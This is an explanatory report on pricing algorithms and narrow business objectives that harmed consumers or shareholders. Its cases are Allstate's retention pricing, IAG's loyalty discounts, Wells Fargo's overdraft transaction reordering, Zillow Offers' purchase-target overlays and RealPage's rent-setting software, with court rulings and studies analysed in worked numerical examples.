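The Markup, a news organization that analyzes data about technology, and the consumer group Consumer Reports (2020) ran a statistical analysis of those pages. They found that the complicated model would simply give larger increases to customers who already paid the most. The Markup's *Texas Drivers Sue Allstate over Secret "Suckers List"* (2020) explains that customers whose new rate should have been lower would hardly benefit, because the plan capped decreases at half of one percent. Under that cap, a driver whose risk justified a cut from $2,000 to $1,600 would pay $1,990.

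It is reasonable to soften sticker shock for customers whose premiums are about to rise. But when the insurer smooths decreases in the same way, customers stay on prices that are too high according to its own risk model, and a retention objective does not penalize those prices as long as the customers stay.

Maryland's regulators rejected the plan over concerns about price optimization, the American term for basing premiums on what customers will tolerate. Allstate called the investigation "inaccurate and misleading" because it concerned "a rating plan that was never used." That is a fair point about Maryland, where nobody paid these prices. But the reporters also found a July 2016 letter, described in The Markup's *What is Suckers List and Why Texas Drivers Sued Its Creator*, in which Allstate told Ohio's insurance department that it was still using the retention model in Texas, though it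 was reviewing the model.

The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) adds that Allstate was using similar algorithms in 10 other states. The reporters lacked the customer data to tell whether those algorithms worked as the Maryland plan would have. The $1 billion overcharge in California is an allegation.

### IAG's loyalty discounts

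Two subsidiaries of Insurance Australia Group (IAG) promised loyal customers discounts while their pricing algorithm allegedly raised the prices to which the discounts applied. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator, sued them in 2023, and the case is still in court. Between January 2017 and December 2022, the two companies renewed more than a million home policies under the SGIO, SGIC and RACV brands. According to ASIC (2023), the algorithm estimated how likely each customer was to renew at different premiums, then gave larger increases to those who were more likely to renew.

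If an algorithm raises a customer's A$1,000 premium by 12% before taking off a 10% loyalty discount, the customer gets the discount but still pays A$1,008. ASIC argues that customers who relied on promises of such discounts may have stayed when they could have found a better price elsewhere.

IAG had already paid heavily for a related failure. In June 2023 the Federal Court fined one of the same subsidiaries A$40 million for failing to give more than 600,000 NRMA customers the full loyalty and no-claims discounts it had promised, as ASIC's *IAL penalised $40 million over pricing discount failures* (2023) reports. After a consultant noticed problems with discounts in 2019, IAG set up a task force of up to 300 people. Romero (2026), in *IAG defeats ASIC's bid to strip privilege from key pricing report*, reports expected refunds of about A$380 million on some four million policies, and a cost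 of A$115 million to run the program.

In the case over the other three brands, ASIC wanted to use a technical report that an actuary wrote for IAG in 2020. Rofe (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited*, ruled in February that legal privilege protects the report. IAG says it delivered on its loyalty offers and did not mislead anyone. The hearing on liability ended on 1 May 2026, and Justice Anderson reserved judgment. Policyholders are pursuing a class action in the Supreme Court of Victoria that also covers people who renewed NRMA home insurance as late as December 2024.

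## Reordering bank transactions to raise overdraft fees

A bank can collect more without raising its prices by charging customers the same fee more often. Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, did this in California from 2001. It charged an overdraft fee for each transaction that exceeded a customer's balance, and it changed its posting order, the order in which a bank subtracts a day's transactions from an account.

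Customers sued the bank in 2007, and Judge William Alsup heard two weeks of evidence in 2010. His 90-page ruling, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law After Bench Trial* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2010), quotes the bank's internal emails and revenue projections at length.

### How the sorting rule multiplies fees

After midnight, a bank's computers collect the previous business day's payments and subtract them from each account. The order matters only if the balance doesn't cover them all. In that case, the account ends up short by the same amount in any order, but the number of payments that draw a fee can vary a lot.

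Alsup gives the example of a customer with $100 who buys ten small items for $99 in total and then one item for $100. If the bank posts the smallest payments first, only the $100 item overdraws the account, and the bank charges one fee. If it posts the largest first, the $100 item uses up the whole balance, and the bank charges a fee for each of the ten small ones.

Posting payments from largest to smallest always produces the most overdraft fees. Payments avoid a fee only while their running total stays within the balance, and putting the largest first makes that total grow as fast as possible, so the fewest payments fit. The bank only has to sort the payments and needs no demand forecast or customer data. Wells Fargo capped the fees at ten a day.

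### Veronica Gutierrez's October day

Veronica Gutierrez opened her first bank account at Wells Fargo in 2002, when she was 18. In early October 2006 she used her debit card for meals, groceries and car parts, and the bank approved every purchase. Twelve transactions posted together after the close of business on Tuesday, October 10.

Her balance was $316.90. The bank first added $17.23 for a car part she had returned, then subtracted an $80 transfer to a relative, a $22 cash withdrawal and a $2 fee for using another bank's cash machine. That left $230.13 to cover eight more payments totaling $253.72, so she would end the night $23.59 short whatever order the bank processed them in.

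| Position | Largest first (as the bank posted them) | Balance | Smallest first | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Groceries, $74.39 | $155.74 | Car part, $3.23 | $226.90 |
| 2 | Check, $65.00 | $90.74 | Hamburger meal, $8.10 | $218.80 |
| 3 | Car part, $47.99 | $42.75 | Sandwich, $11.27 | $207.53 |
| 4 | Restaurant, $26.51 | $16.24 | Car part, $17.23 | $190.30 |
| 5 | Car part, $17.23 | −$0.99, fee | Restaurant, $26.51 | $163.79 |
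| 6 | Sandwich, $11.27 | −$12.26, fee | Car part, $47.99 | $115.80 |
| 7 | Hamburger meal, $8.10 | −$20.36, fee | Check, $65.00 | $50.80 |
| 8 | Car part, $3.23 | −$23.59, fee | Groceries, $74.39 | −$23.59, fee |

At $22 each, the fees came to $88 instead of $22. Gutierrez had overspent by $23.59 and had to deposit $111.59 to get back to zero. Posting her card purchases in the order she made them would also have produced a single fee.

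Two more small purchases over the next two days brought fees of $22 and $33, the second at a higher rate for repeat overdrafts. Alsup blamed the reordering for pushing her into that higher rate. But he also calculated that she would have owed $126.28 instead of $192.28 under the other posting orders, a difference of only three $22 fees, with the $33 fee still charged. So the reordering clearly accounts for $66 of the $143 she paid.

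The size of the harm also depends on which other posting order is used for comparison. Erin Walker, another young customer who testified, paid eight $34 fees in one night in 2007, several of them for coffees and snacks. She would have paid three fees if the bank had posted her smallest payments first, and between five and seven if it had posted them in the order she made them.

### Three changes and what the bank expected from them

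Wells Fargo merged with Norwest in 1998. Wells Fargo posted debit-card purchases from smallest to largest and Norwest did the opposite, so the merged bank had to choose. Its executives considered both orders and chronological order, and chose largest first in early 1999. Ken Zimmerman, an executive vice president, argued against it because of what it would do to customers, and his superiors overruled him. The change reached California in April 2001.

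Two further changes made it more lucrative:

- In December 2001 the bank began sorting debit-card purchases, checks and automatic payments together. Until then it had posted all card purchases first, then checks, then automatic payments. Checks and automatic payments tend to be larger, so they now used up the balance before the small card purchases posted. The bank expected an extra $40 million a year nationwide.
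- In May 2002 it began approving card purchases that customers didn't have the money for, without telling them at the checkout. It had previously declined such purchases at no charge. Staff called the secret credit limit behind these approvals the "shadow line", and the bank expected another $40 million a year from it.

Wells Fargo called the program that included these two changes "Balance Sheet Engineering". After the first change, the share of its California accounts that incurred overdraft fees rose by 7.8%, and the number of overdrafts per overdrawn account rose by 10.1%. Together, these increases imply about 19% more overdrafts if the number of accounts held steady.

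In early 2002 overdraft revenue unexpectedly fell short of the plan. Zimmerman wrote to his boss in April that 4% of overdraft customers produced 40% of the revenue, and that he suspected the new sorting had driven some of them away. Two weeks later he reported the good news that the cause appeared to be larger tax refunds, which customers would soon spend. Wells Fargo thus considered customer retention, which a narrow objective usually omits, but it worried about losing the customers who overdrew most because it depended on their fees.

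Zimmerman also opposed the December 2001 change, partly because he expected it to lead to lawsuits. The people who set the rule therefore knew about the harm to customers and the legal risk beforehand, so it is debatable whether this was a specification failure.

### The bank's justification

At trial, Wells Fargo argued that customers wanted their largest payments to go through first, because those might be the rent or the mortgage. The argument is reasonable for checks, which a bank can return unpaid. In 2009 federal regulators gave a similar reason when they declined to require banks to post the smallest payments first.

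Posting larger payments first does not protect debit card purchases, which the lawsuit was about. Once a bank approves a card purchase, it has promised to pay the merchant and, with rare exceptions, must do so regardless of posting order. Posting a $74 grocery bill ahead of a $3 car part therefore did not benefit Gutierrez. Posting her $65 check ahead of the small purchases did protect it from being the payment her balance couldn't cover, but this cost her three extra fees.

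The bank also had little evidence that the practice helped customers. Two executives said a Norwest survey had shown that customers preferred it, but nobody could produce the survey. The only document from before the change suggesting a benefit to customers was a January 2001 email about checks, which said that the new order "may" ensure payment of the most important one. A federal regulator reported in 2008 that only about a quarter of the banks it surveyed posted transactions from largest to smallest, and Wells Fargo had never advertised the practice as an advantage. Alsup concluded that the bank had invented the justification afterward and that its sole motive was fee revenue.

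He relied partly on the lack of records of any other motive, which is weaker evidence than the emails and projections. The bank said it had no policy of keeping such documents at the time. But the changes took nine to twelve months to plan, and it is hard to see why only the revenue estimates would have survived.

Wells Fargo's software also did not require the same posting order for every customer. Nevada had restricted the posting of checks since 1989, and the bank used a different order there.

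### What the bank told its customers

Wells Fargo's brochures and website said that card purchases came out of an account "immediately" or "automatically", and its online banking pages listed pending purchases in the order customers made them. The account agreement, more than 60 pages long, said that the bank "may, if it chooses" post the largest items first, although it was already doing so. Customers who complained about their fees received a letter that explained the real posting order in plain language.

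Alsup found the practice unfair and fraudulent under California's consumer protection law. He ordered the bank to stop posting debit-card purchases from largest to smallest and to refund about $203 million to customers who had paid extra fees between November 2004 and June 2008.

Arthur Olsen, the customers' expert, reached that figure by recalculating 43 months of transactions account by account, posting card purchases in the order customers had made them wherever the bank had recorded the time. Alsup chose chronological order over smallest-first posting for the comparison because the bank had led people to expect it. Wells Fargo posted about $1.77 billion in overdraft fees to its California customers' accounts over the period, so the refund was roughly 11% of that total. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Olsen left out fees that the bank had reversed or never collected.

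### The appeal and the reinstated award

The appeals court saw the bank's wrongdoing differently. In *Gutierrez v. Wells Fargo*, McKeown (2012) wrote for a three-judge panel that California could not dictate the order in which the bank posted transactions. The National Bank Act of 1864 gives federally chartered banks the power to take deposits and to do whatever that business requires. Their regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, treats choosing a posting order as part of setting prices. A state may not significantly interfere with such a decision, even if the bank made it in bad faith.

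By the same reasoning, California could not punish the bank for failing to disclose its posting order, because that would amount to a state disclosure requirement. It could still punish misleading statements, since a ban on deceiving customers applies to every business and leaves a bank free to choose its posting order. The panel threw out the injunction and the refund, which were both based on the posting order, and sent the case back to the lower court.

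In May 2013 Alsup restored the $203 million award based on deception alone. Wells Fargo objected that Olsen's study measured the effect of the sorting, not of the misleading statements. Alsup rejected this objection in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Judgment* (2013). Because the bank's statements had led customers to expect chronological posting, the difference in fees between the two posting orders still measured what they had lost. The appeals court upheld the award in 2014, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

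After this ruling, California law placed few limits on how a bank's program ordered transactions. It did limit what the bank could tell customers in its brochures and on its website, so a bank that described the same sorting rule honestly would have had a strong defense.

The refund also covered only 43 months, although Wells Fargo began posting card purchases this way in California in 2001 and was still doing so at the time of the trial in 2010. The bank may well have made money from the practice overall. In an earlier class action over its notice about the shadow line, it refunded only $2,080 to 166 customers, though it also agreed to pay their lawyers $2.2 million.

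### Other banks

Customers sued dozens of other banks over the same practice, and a federal panel sent most of these cases to one court in Miami. Most of the large banks settled. In 2011, Bank of America agreed to pay $410 million. Citizens later paid $137.5 million, JPMorgan Chase $110 million, PNC $90 million, TD Bank $62 million and U.S. Bank $55 million. These six settlements total about $865 million.

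### What happened when banks stopped

*In the Red* (Di Maggio, Ma and Williams, 2025) studies how reordering transactions affected customers, using the fact that the lawsuits forced some banks to stop. Its data came from an alternative credit bureau, which tracks borrowing outside the mainstream banking system. After the banks stopped, low-income people took out fewer payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. They also spent more on consumption, their finances improved over the long term, and they gained access to cheaper loans from mainstream lenders.

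Overdraft fees may leave people short of cash, so they borrow at high rates to get to the end of the month. *Bank Ordering of Debit Charges and the Use of Payday Lenders*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives an example of how the order of transactions can cause these fees. Its figures imply that a customer starts the day with $500, deposits $70, and spends $400 on rent, $110 at a cash machine and $60 on groceries. The opening balance and the deposit exactly cover the spending. But if the bank processes the rent, then the cash withdrawal, and only then the deposit, the withdrawal overdraws the account and triggers a $35 fee. That fee leaves too little for the groceries, which trigger a second fee, and the customer ends the day $70 overdrawn.

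Court cases are a useful source of evidence because customers did not choose when their bank would stop reordering transactions. They are not a perfect experiment, because the banks that stopped had been sued, and a bank under legal pressure may have changed other fees at about the same time. New federal overdraft rules also took effect in 2010, during the litigation, and may have had a greater effect on the banks that relied most on overdraft fees.

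A bank whose objective counts only fee revenue records each extra overdraft as a gain, but if Di Maggio and colleagues are right, it is also pushing some of its customers toward payday lenders and away from ordinary bank loans.

### US overdraft rules today

Since July 2010, a Federal Reserve rule has required banks to get a customer's consent before charging for overdrafts on cash-machine withdrawals and one-time debit-card purchases. Banks must offer customers who refuse the same account on the same terms. The rule does not cover checks and automatic payments, because the Federal Reserve reasoned that a declined card costs the customer nothing, while a returned check can bring fees from both the merchant and the bank. The rule also does not regulate the order in which banks post transactions.

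In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer finance, tried to limit the fees themselves through a rule for banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets. They could charge $5 per overdraft, charge enough to cover their costs and losses, or treat overdrafts as loans and make the disclosures required of lenders.

Banks could still have reordered transactions under a $5 limit on overdraft fees, but they would have gained much less from it. Gutierrez's four fees would have come to $20, less than the single $22 fee she would have paid under a fairer order. A bank charging $35 would have collected 86% less from each extra overdraft.

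Congress voted to repeal the rule, and President Trump signed the repeal in May 2025, five months before the limit was due to start. The Congressional Review Act, which Congress used for the repeal, also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes one. Some large banks had already cut their fees voluntarily. Bank of America lowered its overdraft fee from $35 to $10 in 2022, and Capital One dropped overdraft fees.

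## Purchase targets and overpaying for houses at Zillow

Uber, the insurers and Wells Fargo took extra money from their customers, whereas Zillow paid people too much for their houses and its shareholders bore the loss. Zillow is a US company best known for its real estate website. Between 2018 and 2021, its Zillow Offers business bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Its main rivals, Opendoor and Offerpad, also used algorithms to make fast cash offers.

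### From a resale forecast to an offer

Owners could look up their house's Zestimate, the value that Zillow's model estimates for each of more than 100 million US homes, and ask the company for an offer. According to *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an early ruling by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in a lawsuit by Zillow's investors, Zillow then sent a pricing expert, who adjusted the Zestimate. Computer models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. Zillow had to offer enough below the expected resale price to cover repairs, interest, selling costs and a profit margin. In February 2021 it began making initial offers in some markets without the pricing expert.

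Zillow was not yet aiming for much profit. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, told an investment conference that the company wanted to stay within 2% of break-even per house.

Suppose Zillow expects to resell a house for $400,000 and to spend $15,000 on repairs and $25,000 on holding and selling it. To earn $8,000, it should offer $352,000.

Suppose 1,000 owners ask Zillow each month for an offer on a house like this one. At the model's price, 100 accept, and 30 more accept for every 1% that Zillow adds to the offer. A manager with a purchase target of 310 houses a month has to add 7%.

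| | Model's offer | Offer with 7% added |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to the owner | $352,000 | $376,640 |
| Expected profit per house | $8,000 | −$16,640 |
| Houses bought per month | 100 | 310 |
| Expected monthly profit | $800,000 | −$5.2 million |

The manager meets the purchase target, but the business loses money on every house, much as a shop that maximizes sales volume ends up giving its product away.

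The 7% depends only on how many owners accept, not on what the houses will resell for. That makes a missed target hard to interpret. Raising the offers corrects an error if owners refuse because prices have risen faster than the model predicted, but it only adds expense if they refuse because a rival is overpaying or because they would rather sell through an agent. The purchase count is the same in both cases. Accepted offers can be a sign that a model prices well, but paying more to get them doesn't improve the model, so this is a causal failure under Goodhart's law.

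Zillow could also count its purchases at any time, but it learned what it had earned on a house only after repairing and reselling it. Managers could therefore check results against the 2% limit only for houses they had bought some time earlier.

### Project Ketchup

Richard Barton, one of Zillow's founders, returned as chief executive in February 2019 and set a goal for Zillow Offers of $20 billion in revenue within five years, with 5,000 houses bought and sold each month. If he meant annual revenue, that is about $333,000 per house, roughly a house's full sale price. A house resold at a loss would then count almost as much toward the goal as one resold at a profit.

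Much of what is publicly known about Zillow's house purchases in 2021 comes from current and former employees, through press reports and the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) in a lawsuit led by the shareholder Jeremy Jaeger. According to the complaint, Zillow was on course early that year to miss its annual purchase target by a wide margin and was falling behind Opendoor. A senior vice president told a virtual meeting, "This is code red." Managers concluded that the algorithm was underestimating how fast house prices were rising, which left Zillow's offers too low.

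Their response was Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up. From late May or early June to August, Zillow allegedly raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8% above its usual pricing. It did this with overlays, extra amounts added to the price that the models and analysts had chosen. One automatic overlay could add up to 7%.

Several former employees said that overlays added as much as $100,000 to the price of a house. An 8% overlay would add that much only to a house worth $1.25 million, so an increase that large can't have been typical.

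Zillow subtracted estimated repair costs when calculating its offers, so it also raised them by planning less work and paying contractors lower rates. In the example above, reducing the repair budget from $15,000 to $10,000 would add another $5,000 to the offer. But contractors began to refuse the work, and by July many houses were waiting for repairs while Zillow paid interest on them.

| 2021 | Houses bought | Average per month |
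|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1,856 | 619 |
| April to June | 3,805 | 1,268 |
| July to September | 9,680 | 3,227 |

Jaeger's complaint attributes both jumps to the overlays, but the second is better evidence of their effect. If the overlays started in late May or June, they can explain only part of the spring doubling, when Zillow was still rebuilding after halting purchases early in the pandemic. Even at its peak, Zillow was buying about two-thirds of the 5,000 houses a month that Barton wanted.

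Some employees warned in meetings and on Slack that Zillow was paying too much. Managers mostly ignored them or told them that the model was working as intended, according to the *Wall Street Journal* reporting that the complaint quotes. A former employee also recalled that when somebody asked Barton about the backlog at a company-wide meeting in July or August, he replied that the plan for clearing it might involve slowing or stopping purchases.

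The end came quickly. The dates appear in a 2024 court order that Zillow reprinted in Zillow's *Appendix* (2026), filed with its appeal to the US Supreme Court:

- On 18 October 2021 Zillow confirmed that it would stop making new purchases until the end of the year. It blamed a backlog in renovations and shortages of labor and supplies.
- On 31 October analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets reported that Zillow had listed many of its houses for less than it had paid.
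- The next day, news broke that Zillow wanted to sell about 7,000 houses to investors for roughly $2.8 billion.
- On 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and lay off 25% of its staff.

Zillow also wrote down the value of its houses in its accounts by $304 million. Stempel (2026) reported in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* that its shares fell 32% in two days. The 2024 order mentions a write-down "as high as $569 million" on nearly 18,000 houses. The larger figure appears to include the $304 million and further losses that Zillow still expected.

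### Zillow's account and the investors' case

Zillow publicly gave a different explanation for its surge in purchases that summer. On an earnings call in May 2021, its chief financial officer, Allen Parker, admitted that purchases were behind plan and said the company was refining its models to keep up with rising house prices. In June Zillow announced a Zestimate that reacted faster to the market. In August it credited the surge to better pricing models and strong customer demand, and did not mention Project Ketchup.

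Jaeger alleges that these statements misled investors, because the overlays had produced the extra purchases. Zillow denies fraud. In its motion to dismiss, it agreed that it had not relied on algorithms alone, but argued that there was no real distinction between adjusting a pricing model and adding an overlay. It also said it had told investors in August that it was "testing price elasticity in this hot housing market." Both sides therefore agree that Zillow used overlays, but dispute whether the overlays corrected the model or overrode it.

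In December 2022 Judge Thomas Zilly let most of the case proceed. At that stage, a judge must treat the complaint's factual claims as true and decide only whether they make a plausible case. Zilly rejected Zillow's argument about overlays because it contradicted the complaint, without hearing evidence on it. His ruling therefore doesn't establish that the overlays averaged 4% to 8%, or that Zillow's executives knew they were overpaying.

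Later rulings were about whether shareholders could sue as a group. Zillow argued that the overlays could not explain the fall in its share price, because it had not revealed them until 9 and 17 November, after the fall. In September 2025 an appeals court sided with the investors, holding that the news of 2 November had already revealed how serious Zillow's pricing problems were.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* quotes the company's lawyers, who said that Zillow had disclosed the risks of a new business that "simply did not work out." On 28 October Zillow agreed to settle the case for $212.5 million in cash without admitting wrongdoing. Insurance will cover about $48 million of that, Stempel reported, and a judge still has to approve the deal.

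### The case for blaming the forecast

When it closed the business, Zillow told investors that it could not predict house prices accurately enough to buy safely. It said the errors in its forecasts had been far more volatile than it expected.

This is a plausible explanation. Zillow's managers thought the model's estimates were too low in the spring, and by the autumn the company was listing houses for less than it had paid. But the purchase target matters even if Zillow is right. Zillow tried to sell 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. At that price, the 9,680 houses it bought between July and September would have cost close to $3.9 billion. If prices were then 5% below the forecast, it would lose about $194 million. The same error on the 1,856 houses it bought in the first quarter would have cost about $37 million.

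Buying houses quickly is also hard because owners know things about their houses that are missing from a model's data, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbor. The owners who accept an offer therefore tend to be those who were offered too much, a problem economists call adverse selection.

In a hypothetical example, Zillow's model values three houses at $400,000 each because its data on them are identical. The houses would resell for $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000, so the model is right on average. Each owner will take 90% of what the house is worth to avoid the trouble of an ordinary sale, which makes their minimum prices $342,000, $360,000 and $378,000. Zillow offers $352,000 for each house, and only the owner of the least valuable one accepts. After $40,000 in costs, Zillow loses $12,000 on that house instead of earning the $8,000 it had planned.

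If Zillow adds 7% to its offer, the owner of the middle house also accepts, so Zillow buys twice as many houses. Its average loss more than doubles, to $26,640 per house. An expert who visits can spot the damp basement, so leaving experts out of initial offers may have made this problem worse, unless later inspections caught such defects.

Opendoor also faced a lawsuit over claims that it had misled investors about its pricing algorithm. A judge gave final approval to a $39 million settlement in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor's $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026). The case suggests that Zillow was not the only company that had trouble pricing houses, although a settlement doesn't prove the claims behind it.

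### Telling a bad target from a bad forecast

With the right records, anyone could split the loss on each house into its parts. Suppose the house for which the model's offer was $352,000 and Zillow paid $376,640 resold for $390,000 and cost $46,000 to repair, hold and sell. Zillow would have lost $32,640 on it, $40,640 worse than the $8,000 profit it had planned. Of that difference, $10,000 came from the forecast error, $6,000 from higher costs than planned, and $24,640 from the overlay.

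Nobody outside the company can do this for the real houses, but the public figures allow a rough check. A loss of $569 million on 18,000 houses is about $31,600 each, or 8% of a $400,000 house. Overlays of 4% to 8% would have added $16,000 to $32,000 per house, enough to account for between half and all of the loss. The check is rough because Zillow may not have added an overlay to every house, and the repair backlog also cost money.

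Zillow also had a reasonable justification for the overlays when it introduced them. It made about 5.8% per house in the second quarter, well above its 2% limit, so its earlier offers had probably been too low. A 4% overlay would have cut that profit to just under 2%, and an 8% overlay would have turned it into a loss of a little over 2%. But Wacksman acknowledged that a good part of the 5.8% came from rising house prices. Paying extra made sense only if prices kept rising at a similar pace, so the overlays depended on a forecast made less carefully than the model's.

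The most useful evidence would be how managers chose the size of the overlays. They were correcting the model if they added more in cities where houses were reselling above its forecast, but raising offers to meet the purchase target if they added more where purchases lagged behind it. It would also help to know whether they cut the overlays once house price growth slowed, and whether rivals that bought similar houses in the same cities that summer lost as much.

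Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027. Lawyers could question managers about these decisions under oath at the trial, but it won't take place if the judge approves the settlement.

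## Rent-setting software and the trade of occupancy for revenue

Zillow's purchase target rewarded volume over profit, and many apartment managers have long followed a similar rule of keeping the building full. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) note in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that this habit can leave rents below the most profitable level. Since the early 2000s, software companies have offered landlords programs that recommend rents, and the recommended rents may leave more apartments empty if that brings in more money.

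The largest seller of rent-setting software in the US is RealPage, a Texas company. Its products are YieldStar, AI Revenue Management and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought from a competitor in 2017. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that landlords use these products to price about 4.2 million apartments, roughly a tenth of all US rentals and more than 30% of those in buildings with at least 20 units.

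### How the software recommends a rent

RealPage has not published its formulas, but its own materials and the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing about the government's lawsuit against the company, show the main steps:

1. The program collects data from the systems that landlords use to run their buildings, including applications, new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. YieldStar and AI Revenue Management also drew on confidential data from competing landlords.
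2. It forecasts how many apartments will become free by estimating the chance that each tenant with an expiring lease will renew.
3. It forecasts demand by estimating how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in that building.
4. It estimates price elasticity. RealPage says that a building's own rents and vacancies come first in deciding whether a rent should rise or fall, and that pooled rent data from many sources help determine by how much.
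5. It recommends a rent. The manager's screen offers two choices, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates", and the software can also accept recommendations automatically.

Managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of the recommendations.

### One hundred apartments

Suppose a landlord has 100 identical apartments and can choose between two rents.

| | Lower rent | Higher rent |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | $1,500 | $1,600 |
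| Apartments occupied | 98 | 95 |
| Monthly revenue | $147,000 | $152,000 |

For example, a 100-apartment building collects $147,000 a month at a rent of $1,500 and 98% occupancy. At $1,600 and 95% occupancy, it collects $152,000, which is $5,000 more a month, or $60,000 a year, with three more apartments empty. At 95% occupancy, any rent above about $1,547 brings in more than 98% occupancy at $1,500.

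This calculation leaves out several costs. If the higher rent causes 12 more tenants a year to move out, and each move costs $2,500 in cleaning, repainting and advertising, the landlord loses $30,000, half of the gain. Some tenants who stay will resent the increase and leave when they find somewhere else, which this year's revenue does not show.

The calculation also leaves out legal risk. Suppose the landlord reached the higher rent by illegally coordinating with competitors, and tenants proved in court that $40 a month of it was an overcharge. Over 95 apartments, that is $45,600 a year. US antitrust law triples the damages that private plaintiffs win at trial, so the landlord would owe $136,800 for each year, more than twice what it gained.

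The example also assumes that few tenants leave. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that when one building raises its rent by 1%, the number of households that want to live there falls by about 3%. At that rate, a building with exactly 98 willing tenants would keep only about 78 of them at $1,600, and revenue would fall to about $125,000. The increase raises revenue if the building has a waiting list. If 119 households want to live there at $1,500, about 95 still do at $1,600.

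When all the buildings in Calder-Wang and Kim's data raise rents by 1% together, they lose about 1.3% of their tenants, a smaller share than one building would lose by raising its rents alone. The researchers say it is unclear whether RealPage's program used the elasticity for a single building or the lower one for all its users as a group. The lower figure would lead it to recommend higher rents, and a manager who clicked "Accept Rates" would have no easy way to tell which figure it had used.

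### What the Justice Department alleged

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. It alleged competing landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through RealPage's software and use it to align their rents. It also said landlords had discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage organized for its users.

Competitors' data can improve a program's forecasts and help it raise revenue, so a revenue objective favors using the data whether or not doing so is legal.

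Another allegation was that the program had "guardrails", rules that overrode its normal calculations and tended to push rents above competitive levels. According to the Justice Department's press release, the software included features designed to limit rent decreases.

Suppose a program can raise a rent by up to 4% a week but cut it by only 1%. After one busy week, it raises the rent from $1,500 to $1,560. If demand then falls back, the program needs four weekly cuts to return to $1,500, and anyone who signs a one-year lease in the meantime pays extra for the whole year. A landlord who was the only one using this rule would lose tenants to competitors that cut their rents faster, but slow cuts are safer if the competitors use the same rule.

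RealPage has called the allegations against it false. It says that landlords can follow, change or ignore its recommendations, and that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than competitors' rents. The high acceptance rate weakens the first point, although managers might accept most recommendations because they are good.

### The 2025 settlement

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, according to the Associated Press's *New limits for a rent algorithm* (2025). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

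The settlement changes both the data the software can use and some of its features:

| Part of the software | New rule |
|---|---|
| Calculating a rent | It can use the owner's own data and public data, but generally not confidential data from competing properties |
| Training the models | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in force |
| Local patterns | The current models can't estimate effects for areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on confidential data can't go below the national level |
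| Limits on rent changes | Limits must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord sets its own |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must choose the conditions for itself |
| Overrides | RealPage can't prevent or hinder a landlord from rejecting a recommendation |

The first rule has exceptions. For example, a building with less than two years of records can use data from another owner's building, but only if that building is in a different metropolitan area and the first building's owner has no comparable building to use instead.

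RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for confidential data. A monitor will check its compliance for three years, and the Justice Department can extend the monitoring by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years but could end after four, according to Mondaq.

Critics quoted by Common Dreams called the settlement a "sham" and argued that landlords can fix prices with public data too. They have a point, since competing landlords can still get recommendations from the same company's models. But the rules remove the most recent information about competitors, and the equal limits on rent increases and decreases stop the software from keeping rents high by slowing only the cuts. The settlement does not change the software's revenue objective, so a program that uses only one landlord's data can still recommend 95% occupancy at a higher rent, and the landlord can legally accept.

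### What happened to rents and occupancy

Calder-Wang and Kim studied about 37,000 apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used pricing software. They then compared those companies' buildings with buildings of similar quality in the same area that never used the software.

| Year | Market | Rents of software users compared with non-users | Occupancy compared with non-users |
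|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Recession | about 3.8% lower | 0.4 points higher, not statistically significant |
| 2015 | Recovery | about 2.7% higher | 0.7 points lower |

For a landlord with 100 apartments, 95 of them occupied at $1,500, the 2015 changes would add about $2,800 a month in revenue. The 2009 changes would reduce revenue by about $4,800 a month, because the rent cut attracted too few extra tenants to make up for it. The software may have cut rents too far. But the data are for advertised rents, so they would miss any discounts, such as a free month, that non-users may have offered.

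The lower rents in 2009 are good evidence that landlords using the software responded to falling demand faster than non-users did. If the software's only effect had been to coordinate landlords, rents would have stayed high. The 2015 results are harder to interpret, because detecting rising demand early and coordinating landlords would both raise rents and leave more apartments empty.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at neighborhoods where more buildings used the same software. Buildings using it there charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. If strong local demand were the reason, occupancy should have been higher too. The number of nearby buildings using the other company's software made no clear difference to rents. Higher costs in those neighborhoods could still explain the pattern, so the researchers also modeled how renters choose apartments in ten cities.

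They used the model to test whether each owner seemed to maximize its own profit or the joint profit of everyone using the same software. From 2009 to 2017, joint profit fitted the data better for both RealPage's users and LRO's. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage bought LRO, the test could not clearly distinguish full coordination among the combined users from competition. They estimate that coordination cost renters about $25 a month in 2019, on an average rent of about $1,800. Their higher estimate of $53 assumes that RealPage's and LRO's users fully coordinated with each other after the merger.

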